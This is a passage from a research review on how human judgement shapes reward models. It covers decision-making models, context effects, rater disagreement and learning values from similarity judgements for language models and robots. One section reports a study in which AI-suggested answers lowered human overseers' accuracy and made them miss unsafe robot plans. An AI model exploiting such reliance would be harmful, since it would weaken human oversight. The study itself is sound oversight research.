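This is the Bradley–Terry formula with $av/s^2$ in place of the difference between two scores. If the drift rate depends on how much better A is than B, the score difference a reward model learns depends on both that gap in quality and how careful the raters were. A rater for whom $av/s^2$ is 1 picks A 73% of the time. If the same rater hurries and halves the distance between the boundaries, they pick A only 62% of the time. A developer who saw only the labels would conclude that the two responses were closer in quality.

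Evidence built up faster in the perceptual task than in the preference task, and people were also more cautious. Their choices followed the dots more consistently and took slightly longer. People may not be less careful in general when judging what they like, because the stakes also differed. In the perceptual task, a correct answer won one unit of money and a wrong one lost one, a difference of two units. In the preference task, an urn with 60 white marbles was worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average and the reference urn was worth nothing, so choosing the better urn gained a tenth as much. Dutilh and Rieskamp think the stakes explain the extra caution. They also mention the possibility that people kept a similar pace in both tasks, which would require less caution where evidence builds up slowly.

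Choosing between gambles is also an unusually simple kind of preference, because the average winnings can be calculated. In the preferential task, evidence against an urn counted for more than evidence in its favour. Dutilh and Rieskamp contrast this with an earlier experiment by Zeigenfuse and colleagues, which used flashing dots and found that people seemed to weigh outcomes optimistically. So even for gambles, how value affects a decision depends on the display.

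In experiments at the University of Zurich, people saw pairs of food pictures and said either which item was larger or which they would rather eat. Polanía's *Neural oscillations and synchronization differentially support evidence accumulation* describes recordings of the brain's electrical activity during these choices. A signal over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, tracked the build-up of evidence for both questions. A similar signal over the frontal cortex appeared only when people chose what to eat, and the more closely the two signals were synchronised, the more accurate those choices were.

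Recordings can't show whether the brain needs this synchrony to make the choice. To test this, Polanía, Moisa and colleagues (2015) applied weak alternating currents over both areas in 27 people (*The precision of value-based choices depends causally on fronto-parietal phase coupling*). When the two currents were out of step, people chose less accurately between foods but judged size as well as before. Fitting the diffusion model suggested that people still gave each food the same value on average, but the value varied more from one trial to the next. In-step currents had no detectable effect in a second group, so the disruption came from the currents' timing, not from the stimulation itself.

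*Causal evidence for a domain-specific role of left superior frontal sulcus* (Barretto-Garcia, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in another part of the frontal cortex. After magnetic stimulation there, 20 people judged size less accurately, apparently because they needed less evidence before deciding, but their food choices were as accurate as before. Differences in size predicted only the size judgements, and differences in how much people liked the foods predicted only the food choices, so people used different information for each question even though the pictures were identical.

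In these studies, a choice between foods counted as accurate if it agreed with the ratings the same person had given earlier, so a change of mind counted as a mistake.

Moral choices fit the same pattern. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that one version of the diffusion model described moral and perceptual choices equally well, although they involved different brain activity. Summerfield and Tsetsos (2012), in *Building bridges between perceptual and economic decision-making*, had already proposed studying perceptual and economic decisions together. This work supports using the same kind of formula for both kinds of judgement, but it gives no reason to expect that a representation that works for one will contain the information needed for the other.

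### Context changes both kinds of judgement

Context effects contradict the idea that preference depends on the circumstances while perception is stable. In the best known, the attraction effect, adding an option that is similar to A but slightly worse makes people more likely to choose A over B. Shops can use this by placing an overpriced version of a product next to the one they want to sell.

Trueblood, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, found that a decoy can change people's choices even in a task that doesn't involve preferences. They showed people three rectangles and asked which had the largest area. Adding a decoy that was similar in shape to one rectangle, but a little smaller, made people more likely to choose that rectangle. Two other context effects known from consumer choice also appeared. Spektor, Kellen and Klauer (2022) studied the opposite, called the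 repulsion effect, in which a decoy makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. They found the effect to be robust in both preferential and perceptual choices, and a leading model of context effects couldn't explain choices and response times together.

Both effects break an assumption of reward modelling. If people choose among several options according to fixed scores, the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives

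$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\,r_A - r_B}$$

whatever else is on offer. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, and a decoy then attracts 4% of them. The formula predicts 48% for each of the original options. An attraction effect might give 53% and 43% instead. The raters for InstructGPT and the Community dataset also compared several responses at once. Language models often write several near-copies of one answer, so some of these labels could reflect which responses appeared together. The size of this effect in preference data is unknown.

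Similarity depends on context as well. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% picked Sweden and 36% picked Hungary. When Norway took Poland's place, only 14% picked Sweden and 60% picked Hungary. The presence of Norway made Scandinavia an obvious group, which left Austria with Hungary, while Poland had made the communist countries an obvious group. Tversky explained similarity by the features that two things share and those that only one of them has:

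$$s(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features of $a$ and $b$, and $f$ measures how much a set of features matters. The weights $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much shared and distinctive features count. The context changes $f$, because a feature matters more when it helps to sort the items at hand. AligNet gives each picture the same vector whichever other pictures appear with it, so it can only learn an average over the contexts in its training triplets.

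Measuring the rectangles shows that the decoy misled people, but no comparable measurement can settle how similar two countries are or how good a poem is. If people's preference between two poems changes when a third is added, the developer has to decide which preference the reward model should learn.

### How far people agree

People may also disagree more about what is good than about what is there, but how much they disagree about what is good depends on the subject. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger Shared Taste for Natural Aesthetic Domains than for Artifacts of Human Culture*, asked people how much they liked various kinds of picture. They separated shared taste from private taste, which is stable in one person but differs between people. Taste in faces and landscapes was largely shared, while taste in buildings and artworks was much more private. The noise ceiling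 for evaluative judgements can therefore be high or low.

Agreement in preference datasets also varies widely. Comparing it with agreement about similarity requires allowing for guessing, which gives 50% agreement with two options and 33% with three. The last column of the table therefore shows how far agreement rises from the guessing level towards 100%. The figures for pictures come from Levels, Muttenthaler and colleagues' dataset. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) measured agreement about chatbot answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers.

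| Judgement | Who agreed | Agreement | Above guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, two categories | One person and the majority | 89.2% | 84% |
| Better chatbot answer, ties left out | Two raters | 81% | 62% |
| Better InstructGPT response | Two contractors | 72.6% | 45% |
| Odd one out, three categories | One person and the majority | 61.9% | 43% |
| Better summary of a news article | Two labellers | 66.9% | 34% |
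| Better assistant response | Researcher and crowdworker | About 63% | 26% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with another individual. Even so, the levels of agreement for the two kinds of judgement overlap. People agree about which of three unrelated objects is the odd one out roughly as much as contractors agree about which response is better, and the noise ceiling for THINGS, at about 67%, is also halfway between guessing and certainty. Similarity judgements are a clean signal when the answer is obvious, but they aren't cleaner than preference judgements in general.

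Low agreement can mean that people want different things, or that some of them are wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreements in preference datasets and traced most of them to vague prompts and differences in taste about matters such as style, length and refusals. Reward models trained in the usual way could still score one response clearly higher when people were divided. HelpSteer3 reports far higher agreement, with a weighted kappa (another measure that corrects for guessing) of about 0.9, but this was calculated after removing the ratings furthest from the others. Removing those ratings makes the labels more consistent whether the outlying raters were careless or had different tastes.

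Questions with known answers show how often people's judgements could be wrong. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether a robot's plan is safe. The most common answer among three people was correct 62.5% of the time. The researchers chose tasks that were hard for AI models, so the figure would be higher for everyday questions, but it shows that a majority vote can't be relied on to remove mistakes.

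If most disagreement between judges were error, collecting more votes should gradually reveal the right answer, but where judges differ in taste, more votes reveal the most common taste. This may be one reason WorldPM's results on subjective tests did not improve with more data.

### Preferences that form during the question

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often have no ready-made preference and work one out when someone asks. When they do, the method of asking influences the result. This report has so far treated each person as already having a preference, which a rater's label records more or less accurately.

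The classic evidence is the preference reversal. People choose between, for example, a bet that is very likely to win $4 and one with a one-in-three chance of winning $16. Many choose the safer bet, but when asked what price they would accept for each, the same people often put a higher price on the riskier one. Neither answer is obviously mistaken. A common explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning.

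Reward model datasets also collect judgements in different ways. People scored single responses from 1 to 100 for PRISM and picked the best of four for Community. If the two methods draw attention to different qualities, a model could learn one dataset perfectly and still mispredict the labels in the other, even if the same people had labelled both.

Preferences can also change while the method stays the same. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* reanalyses an experiment in which 30 people said how much they would pay for each of 60 snacks, then chose between pairs. Each snack appeared several times, so the researchers could track its value, and they found that values changed during the session. For all but four people, values inferred from their other choices predicted a choice better than the prices they had named. The researchers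 argue that people build up a snack's value as they think, by recalling and imagining what would make it desirable.

Choosing between options may change how much a person values them. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, study the tendency for people to rate an option more highly after choosing it and less highly after rejecting it. They also note that people take longer to choose between options they value about equally, and that earlier ratings predict these choices less well. In preference data, a single label is also least informative for such pairs.

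This gives a reward model two ways to fail in a new setting. Let $g(x)$ be the model's prediction of how many people prefer the first response in a pair $x$. Let $f_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the true shares in the training setting and in the new one. The error in the new setting is

$$g(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x) = \underbrace{[g(x) - f_{\text{old}}(x)]}_{\text{model's error}} + \underbrace{[f_{\text{old}}(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x)]}_{\text{moved target}}$$

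Suppose the model predicts that 70% of people will prefer the first of two responses. The original raters would have split 72 to 28, and people in the new setting split 45 to 55. The model is off by 25 points in the new setting, but by only 2 points for its original raters. A model that predicted the original raters perfectly would be off by 27 points in the new setting. Neither a better base model nor protecting its features would help. The developer would need labels from the new setting, or a model of how the setting changes people's judgements.

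Most tests of reward models, including those between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, can't separate these terms because the two groups of people haven't judged the same pairs. Balagopalan and colleagues could separate them because both of their groups judged the same items.

### Predicting choices between gambles

Research on gambles offers the clearest case, because an experimenter can describe a gamble completely with a few numbers and present the same one in a laboratory and online. Classic theories give each gamble a value by adding up its possible outcomes:

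$$V = \sum_i w(p_i)\, u(x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an amount of money and $p_i$ its probability, while $u$ and $w$ describe how people perceive amounts and probabilities. The difference between the values of two gambles gives the probability of choosing one over the other, as in a reward model.

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making*, collected online choices on about 13,000 pairs of gambles, far more than earlier studies. They trained neural networks with different assumptions built in. With this much data, flexible networks predicted choices better than the classic theories did. The most accurate networks let the value of a gamble depend on the gamble it was paired with. A conventional reward model can't represent this dependence because it scores each response alone, though models that read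 two responses together, like those used to test RRM and Crome, could in principle represent it.

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling Dataset Bias in Machine-Learned Theories of Economic Decision-Making*, then tested how well such networks transfer. Networks trained on laboratory choices predicted online choices poorly, and vice versa. The cause was clearest when one gamble was better than the other in every respect. People online chose the better gamble less reliably than people in the laboratory, and their choices were closer to an even split.

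The researchers suspected that online participants made noisier decisions. A simple version of this idea is that a share $\epsilon$ of them answer at random:

$$P_{\text{online}} = (1-\epsilon)\,P_{\text{lab}} + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

If 95% of people in the laboratory choose the better gamble and 30% of people online answer at random, about 82% of people online choose it. When Thomas and colleagues added a more structured form of noise to a network trained on laboratory data, that network predicted the online choices better than any other model that hadn't been trained on them. So a simple model of the participants could largely describe how choices differed between the two settings. The network trained on online data had learned some of its participants' inattention as if it were part of their preferences. A reward model could learn the inattention of tired or hurried raters in the same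 way.

Behavioural theory can also directly improve predictions. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning*, combined a machine learning method with a theory called BEAST. According to the theory, people estimate a gamble's average value and also imagine a few possible outcomes, sometimes with a bias such as treating all outcomes as equally likely. The combined model takes the theory's prediction as an input and learns when to correct it. It won a competition for predicting choices and outperformed neural networks trained on large datasets. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than people's choices in other settings did.

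BEAST describes how people make mistakes or take shortcuts when they choose. No equally precise theory exists for people comparing two long texts. The nearest equivalents for reward models are the list of attributes in Crome and the principles that DeepSeek-GRM generates, but these describe what should matter in an answer, not how people choose between answers.

*A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model meant to predict human choices without a separate theory for each task. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in nearly every experiment. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure,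 or tested it in a domain missing from the training data.

Critics doubt that this success reflects an understanding of the tasks. *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (Bowers, Puebla and colleagues, 2025) found that the model could recall 256 digits in order, while most people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from several tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and the model often still predicted people's original answers fairly well. This suggests that it was relying on patterns in the choices themselves, much as the reward models in GENIES relied on familiar-looking text. Neither criticism shows that Centaur's predictions are wrong within the range of the experiments, but both are reasons to be wary of using it for conditions in which nobody has observed people.

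### What human feedback measures

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, extend these concerns to AI development as a whole. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, they point out that every stage of making AI systems safe depends on human judgements, from choosing training data to overseeing systems in use. They argue that the cognitive and social properties of these judgements have received surprisingly little study. They name five bottlenecks: biased and context-sensitive judgement, plural and contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of the expertise needed to check answers.

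*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by several of the same researchers, raises the question of what human feedback signals measure. It cites decades of research showing that irrelevant options shift preferences, that a number seen beforehand skews an estimate, and that people stop searching once an option seems good enough. Researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements of open-ended text. Most of the experiments described above used dots, snacks or gambles, so the argument supports running new studies more than it supports any estimate of how distorted current preference data is.

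Amplifying human supervision is meant to keep it reliable as AI systems improve. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, a Claude Sonnet model offered three candidate answers with short reasons. In the other, a Gemini model split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the split task. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the candidate answers reduced people's accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6%. Splitting the task had a similar effect on the questions that Gemini got wrong. People with help also missed more of the unsafe robot plans.

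The comparison was observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. If the effect is real, AI help could make labels look better when quality is measured by agreement, because raters who rely on the same model will tend to agree. It could also remove the corrections that made human labels worth collecting. The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 produced useful labels with some help from language models, but they also ran searches and code, which gave them evidence that didn't come from a model's output.

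Better tools and more attention would reduce errors and haste, but they wouldn't determine which judgement to collect when careful people's answers depend on how the question is asked. For the dress code, the school can collect verdicts, because those are what it enforces. A chatbot's developer has to choose between what users pick from a pair of answers, what they would say about one answer alone, and what they would think of it a week later. A reward model trained on any one of these may predict the others badly.

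## Using similarity judgements to learn values and robot rewards

People can say which two of three things are most alike without deciding which is best. Two users of a household robot may disagree about how close to a laptop it should carry a drink, but both notice the distance. If similarity judgements can teach a model which features people notice, it might need only a few preference labels to learn how each person values them. AligNet used such judgements to improve recognition. Researchers have tried to go further and learn values from similarity judgements about short descriptions of actions and about robot movements.

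### How a reward spreads between actions

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) imagine a robot assistant that steals sweets and receives a penalty. The robot should learn from this to avoid other actions its owner would consider harmful, without having to try them first.

Their method relies on a kernel, which is a table of how alike every two actions are. Here is an invented kernel for three actions:

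| | Steal a coin | Refuse to pay a taxi driver | Buy a coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal a coin | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Refuse to pay a taxi driver | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Buy a coffee | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose people rate actions from 0 (very immoral) to 100 (very good), and the agent expects 50 for anything it knows nothing about. It steals a coin and gets a score of 10, which is 40 below neutral. The kernel passes on 0.8 of that to refusing to pay, for a prediction of 18, and 0.2 of it to buying a coffee, for a prediction of 42. The agent then buys a coffee and gets 70. With several known scores, the prediction for a new action is

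$$\hat{y} = 50 + k^\top K^{-1}(y - 50)$$

Here $y$ lists the known scores, $k$ the new action's similarities to the known actions, and $K$ the known actions' similarities to one another. The inverse of $K$ keeps two nearly identical known actions from counting twice. The prediction for refusing to pay is now 22.

The agent's prediction depends on the kernel. A language model might compare actions by subject and rate refusing to pay a taxi driver as more similar to buying a coffee (0.8) than to stealing (0.3), because both concern payment. Given the same scores for buying a coffee and stealing, the agent would then predict 60 for refusing to pay and consider it acceptable.

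Wynn and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that errors in $k$ are more harmful than errors of the same size in $K$. An agent can therefore tolerate some error in its estimates of how similar familiar actions are to one another, but it needs to identify accurately which of them a new action resembles.

### Fifty actions and ten human values

The first experiment used simulated values. Its kernel was built directly from the moral scores, after between 0 and 50 of the 50 scores had been replaced with random ones. In more than 2,300 runs with three kinds of learning agent, the correlation between the kernel's accuracy and the agent's average reward was 0.65 to 0.75. Agents with badly corrupted kernels did worse than an agent with no kernel. This experiment confirms the mathematics, but it assumes that similarity reflects moral value, which is the claim that needs testing.

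The main experiment used 50 situations from a dataset about ethics, rewritten as actions such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Half of the 400 participants rated how similar pairs of actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. The other half rated the actions on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness, popularity and difficulty, with 20 people for each quality. The average rating served as the agent's reward.

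The agent spent 1,000 steps learning about 25 of the actions, choosing from ten at a time. It then chose among the other 25 with no further learning. Its kernel came from one of 20 language models, whose similarity scores had correlations with people's ranging from 0.06 to 0.40.

Among the unseen actions, agents with more human-like kernels chose more moral ones. The correlation between a kernel's agreement with people and the agent's average moral score was 0.63. It was 0.77 when the researchers counted only agreement about how new actions relate to familiar ones, and 0.50 when they counted only agreement about the familiar ones, as the theory predicts. For eight of the other nine qualities, the correlation with overall agreement was between 0.23 and 0.61.

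Better language models may be better at everything, including agreeing with people. To address this, Wynn and colleagues blended increasing proportions of the human kernel into each model's kernel, and the agents improved steadily whichever model they started from. The significance tests are less convincing because they seem to count repeated runs with the same language model as separate observations. With only 20 models, a correlation as low as 0.13 couldn't otherwise be significant.

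The results for safety during learning were mixed. For morality and three other qualities, agents with more human-like kernels earned higher average rewards but chose slightly more actions that scored below 50. These actions mostly scored just below 50, and the same agents chose far fewer very bad actions.

Difficulty was the exception among the ten qualities. Its correlation on unseen actions was −0.24, which the researchers report as not significant. They suspect that difficulty varies too much from person to person. That may be part of the explanation, but people's similarity ratings seem to contain some information about difficulty. A kernel built directly from those ratings earned an average of 66.2 for difficulty on unseen actions, compared with 42.6 for a kernel based on description length. A language model could come to agree more with people overall without agreeing more on the features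 that make actions difficult.

The length-based kernel was part of a control experiment, in which the researchers also rewarded agents for choosing long descriptions. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Kernel | Reward | While learning | Unseen actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human similarity | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human similarity | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
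| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

During learning, the agent performed best when its kernel matched the reward. On unseen actions, the human kernel performed slightly better even when the reward was length, which the researchers attributed to a few unlucky splits between seen and unseen actions. Length is also a weak baseline for predicting morality. A kernel based on subject matter, like the one that treated refusing to pay as similar to buying a coffee, would be a harder test.

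Another explanation is possible because people rated how similar two actions were without being told in what respect. Some may have rated two actions as similar because both were morally wrong, and to that extent the kernel already contains moral judgements. Comparing the similarity ratings with the differences between moral scores would show how much this matters.

Chat models may not need a kernel for actions this simple. When nine of them chose actions directly, with past rewards listed in the prompt, most averaged less than one immoral choice while learning.

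### Asking which movements are alike

A robot that learns from raw sensor data has no such knowledge. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated robot arm on a tabletop. Each trajectory, or record of a movement, contained 2,037 numbers, but the simulated user's preferences depended on only four features: the arm's distance from the table, from a laptop and from a person, and whether it held its cup upright. A conventional reward model has to discover these features and learn their importance from the same preference labels, so it can easily learn a shortcut.

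SIRL separates the two jobs. People first see three trajectories and pick the two that are most alike. A network learns to represent each trajectory as a short list of numbers, with similar trajectories close together. If someone picks trajectories 1 and 2, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max(0,\; d_{12} - d_{13} + m) + \max(0,\; d_{12} - d_{23} + m)$$

Here $d_{12}$ is the distance between the representations of trajectories 1 and 2, and $m$ is the margin by which the similar pair must be closer, like the 0.05 in Sundaram and colleagues' loss. The researchers then freeze this network and use one person's preferences to train a small reward model on top of it with the Bradley–Terry loss.

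In simulation, Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with learning features from the same number of preference questions, answered either by one simulated person or by 10 or 50 with different tastes. With 100 similarity questions, SIRL did no better on the robot arm than an untrained network with random weights. With 1,000, it recovered the four features best and led to the most accurate reward models for 20 new sets of preferences. The untrained network's features often beat those learned from preferences. The researchers explain that preference training can pick up shortcuts, and that starting from the wrong features is worse than starting from none.

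The simulated user always measured similarity by the four features exactly. To test real answers, the researchers recruited ten people, most with a technical background, and simplified the task to two features, distance from the table and from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions. A representation learned from their pooled similarity answers was about twice as predictive of the two features as a random network. Reward models built on it also predicted the participants' preferences better (p = 0.02).

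The result most relevant to generalisation came from leaving out each of the ten participants in turn. A representation trained on the other nine people's similarity answers worked almost as well for the tenth person's preferences, though its advantage over a random network was only just significant (p = 0.04). People can apparently share the work of teaching features even if they want different things. But all ten had heard the same explanation of which two features mattered, and Bobu and colleagues say they had almost engineered the participants' representations. The study also did not compare these features with preference-trained ones, so the evidence that similarity questions are a better use of people's time comes only from simulation.

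Some participants struggled to decide which trajectories were alike when both features changed. Is a movement high above the table and near the laptop more like one that is high and far from the laptop, or one that is low and near it? The answer depends on how much each feature matters to the person, so similarity judgements may not be independent of preferences.

### Similar in which respects?

That difficulty exposes a gap in the argument from similarity to value. Spreading a reward from one item to its neighbours works only if nearby items have similar values. Written as a condition on the true reward $r$ and the distance $d$ between representations, this is

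$$|r(x) - r(y)| \le K\,d(x, y)$$

with a reasonably small $K$. Suppose two medical answers are 0.01 apart because they differ in a single digit, and the digit makes one of them dangerous. If their true rewards differ by 5, $K$ has to be at least 500. The condition then allows two answers at a distance of 1 to differ by 500, so knowing the reward of one tells the model nothing useful about the other.

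A general sense of similarity can't guarantee a small $K$, because most of what makes two texts alike, such as subject, length and tone, may have little to do with which is better. Placing equally good items far apart is less dangerous than placing good and bad items close together. It requires extra labels, since a good score for returning a lost wallet won't raise the predicted score for comforting a friend, but it doesn't raise the predicted score of something harmful.

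One solution is to let preferences decide which differences count. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, do this for robots that learn from video with a method called RAPL. A person ranks three videos of a robot from best to worst. RAPL treats the second-best video as more similar to the best one than the worst is, and trains the representation to agree:

$$P = \frac{e^{-d_{12}}}{e^{-d_{12}} + e^{-d_{13}}}$$

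Here $d_{12}$ is the distance from the best video to the second-best, and $d_{13}$ the distance from the best to the worst. This is the Bradley–Terry model with distances in place of scores. The paper describes its aim as representational alignment, but its labels are evaluative judgements rather than ordinary similarity judgements. The method converts these labels into similarities.

RAPL then computes the reward by comparing a video of the robot's behaviour with a video of someone's preferred behaviour. It matches frames between the two videos so that the total distance between matched frames is as small as possible, much as DIAL compares two datasets. Each frame of the robot's video gets a higher reward the closer it is to the frames it matches.

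### Distractors and a new robot body

Tian and colleagues tested RAPL on a simulated Franka robot arm that had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. A programmed reward stood in for the human user. With 150 rankings, RAPL produced policies that succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as policies trained on the true reward. Policies from a conventional reward model trained on the same rankings succeeded about 10% of the time at most. Doubling the conventional model's rankings to 300 improved its results, but they remained worse than RAPL's with 150. With only 25 rankings, RAPL's policies still succeeded about 45% of the time.

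The conventional reward model attended to the robot's arm and the background, while RAPL attended to the objects and the goal. In a harder version of the task, the table held objects of several colours and shapes, and only shape mattered. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, and again no other method did better than about 10%.

Unlike the conventional reward model, RAPL used ten expert demonstrations in its reward, which may explain some of its lead. The demonstrations alone don't explain the result, because other methods that matched frames to the same demonstrations, but used representations trained without preferences, also failed. Both RAPL and the conventional model trained only the last layer of a small image network, so a stronger network might narrow the gap.

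To test how the reward generalises to a different robot body, the researchers learned a reward from videos of the Franka arm and used it to train another arm, the Kuka. The table shows the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one.

| Robot and task | RAPL | Conventional reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Franka, pushing objects together | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Franka, with distractors | 0.61 | 0.26 |
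| Kuka, pushing objects together | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Policies for the Kuka succeeded about as often with RAPL as with the true reward, and hardly ever with the alternatives. But RAPL's correlation and the conventional model's both fell by about a fifth when the robot's body changed. By this measure, RAPL did better on the new arm because its reward was better to begin with, not because the change hurt it less. The results with distractors are stronger evidence of robustness, since RAPL's correlation held steady while the conventional model's fell by about a third.

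Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, used a real Franka arm and real preferences. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, put a fork gently into a bowl, and hold a bag of crisps by its edges to avoid crushing them. For each task, the researchers trained RAPL on 20 human rankings, used it to label 200 more, and fine-tuned the robot's policy on those with DPO. The scores below are the share of 15 object arrangements in which the user approved of the policy's behaviour.

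| Source of the preference labels | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| RAPL, from 20 human rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Conventional reward model, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Conventional reward model, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 100 human rankings used directly | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

RAPL did about as well on average as a method using five times as many human labels, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. But with 15 arrangements, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials. Tian and colleagues report no study with several users, and they did not repeat the test of changing the robot's body on real robots.

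RAPL lacks one advantage of SIRL, whose participants could share a representation. RAPL's representation is trained to keep what matters for one preference, and nothing in the training encourages it to keep other information. If one user cares about shape and the next about colour, the second may have to train a new representation.

### Similarity for a purpose

Which similarities matter can also change with the task, even for one person. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that has watched someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. A vision model finds a washing-up brush most similar to the paintbrush, while a model that compares words may choose a toothbrush. If the person was packing art supplies, the best match is modelling clay, which resembles a paintbrush in neither way. If the person only wanted painting supplies, the robot should not pack the clay.

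GIFT therefore makes similarity depend on the person's intent. It gives GPT-4o descriptions of the person's demonstrations alongside other ways the robot could have moved, and asks what the person was trying to do. When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether the object is relevant to that intent. If it is, GIFT treats it as the training object that plays the same role, and otherwise as a distractor. The reward for a new trajectory $\xi'$ is

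$$\tilde{R}(\xi') = R\bigl(f(\xi')\bigr)$$

where $f$ replaces the new objects with their training equivalents and $R$ is the original reward function. Nothing needs retraining. While AligNet, SIRL and RAPL change the representation, GIFT changes the input so that the old reward function sees something familiar.

The researchers tested GIFT on four tasks with more than 50 objects, using different objects for training and testing. They measured how often the reward function picked the trajectory that a simulated person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by about 7% on two simpler tasks, carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill, and by about 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer. The other methods included comparing pictures, comparing words, and using GPT-4o to match objects without giving it the intent. That last method often treated relevant objects as distractors, so including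 the intent helped in a way that GPT-4o's general knowledge alone did not.

The methods that compared pictures or words still did poorly when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the similarity threshold. At any threshold, a paper ring is more similar to a diamond ring than a laptop is, even though the laptop is the one that belongs in a drawer for valuables.

GIFT uses no human similarity judgements. Its success depends on GPT-4o naming the intent at the right level of generality, since "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies" can both explain the same demonstration. Amin and colleagues note that the method doesn't detect its own uncertainty. The robot also received the objects' names, which it might get wrong if it had to identify the objects from camera images. GIFT gives a new object the same reward as its training equivalent, so it can't represent a difference that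 the training objects never showed, such as the need to keep clay away from a clean shirt.

Research on language models also suggests that the kind of similarity matters. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models to follow one value at a time and measured how this changed their adherence to 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They then tried to predict which values would rise or fall together. Similarity between the values' written descriptions was a very poor predictor, with a correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on the models' activations when applying the values reached 0.45, out of an achievable maximum of 0.89. The study tested policies rather than reward models, and its similarities didn't come from people. Still, values with similar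 descriptions may not generalise alike, so a developer who asked raters to compare descriptions could end up with the wrong kernel.

### Reward models for language

Searches of research preprints in early December 2026 found no large language reward model trained on human similarity judgements. The searches did not cover company announcements or the wider web, so such a model may exist.

None of the closest work uses human similarity judgements to train language models or their reward models. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) compared language models with people on the similarity of words. Even small models often agreed with the majority's choice, but distances in the models' representations did not capture human disagreement well. The paper suggests training language models on such judgements, as researchers have done with vision models, but doesn't try it. *Aligned Machine* (2026) uses human comparisons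 of texts and images only to evaluate models, and finds that their agreement with people varies with the kind of material. *GRAM* (2025) trains a reward model in two stages, as SIRL does, but its first stage teaches the model to generate pairs of responses to a prompt, without using human judgements of how similar the responses are.

Applying SIRL's question to chatbot answers would be harder than applying it to robot arms. Raters would have to read three long answers, rather than the two in a preference comparison, and the answers could differ in accuracy, tone, detail and safety at once. Some of SIRL's participants struggled with just two features. A developer could make the question easier by specifying the kind of similarity that matters, for example by asking which two answers would leave a patient equally safe. But to answer that, a rater would have to judge how safe each one is, so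 the developer might as well collect the safety ratings.
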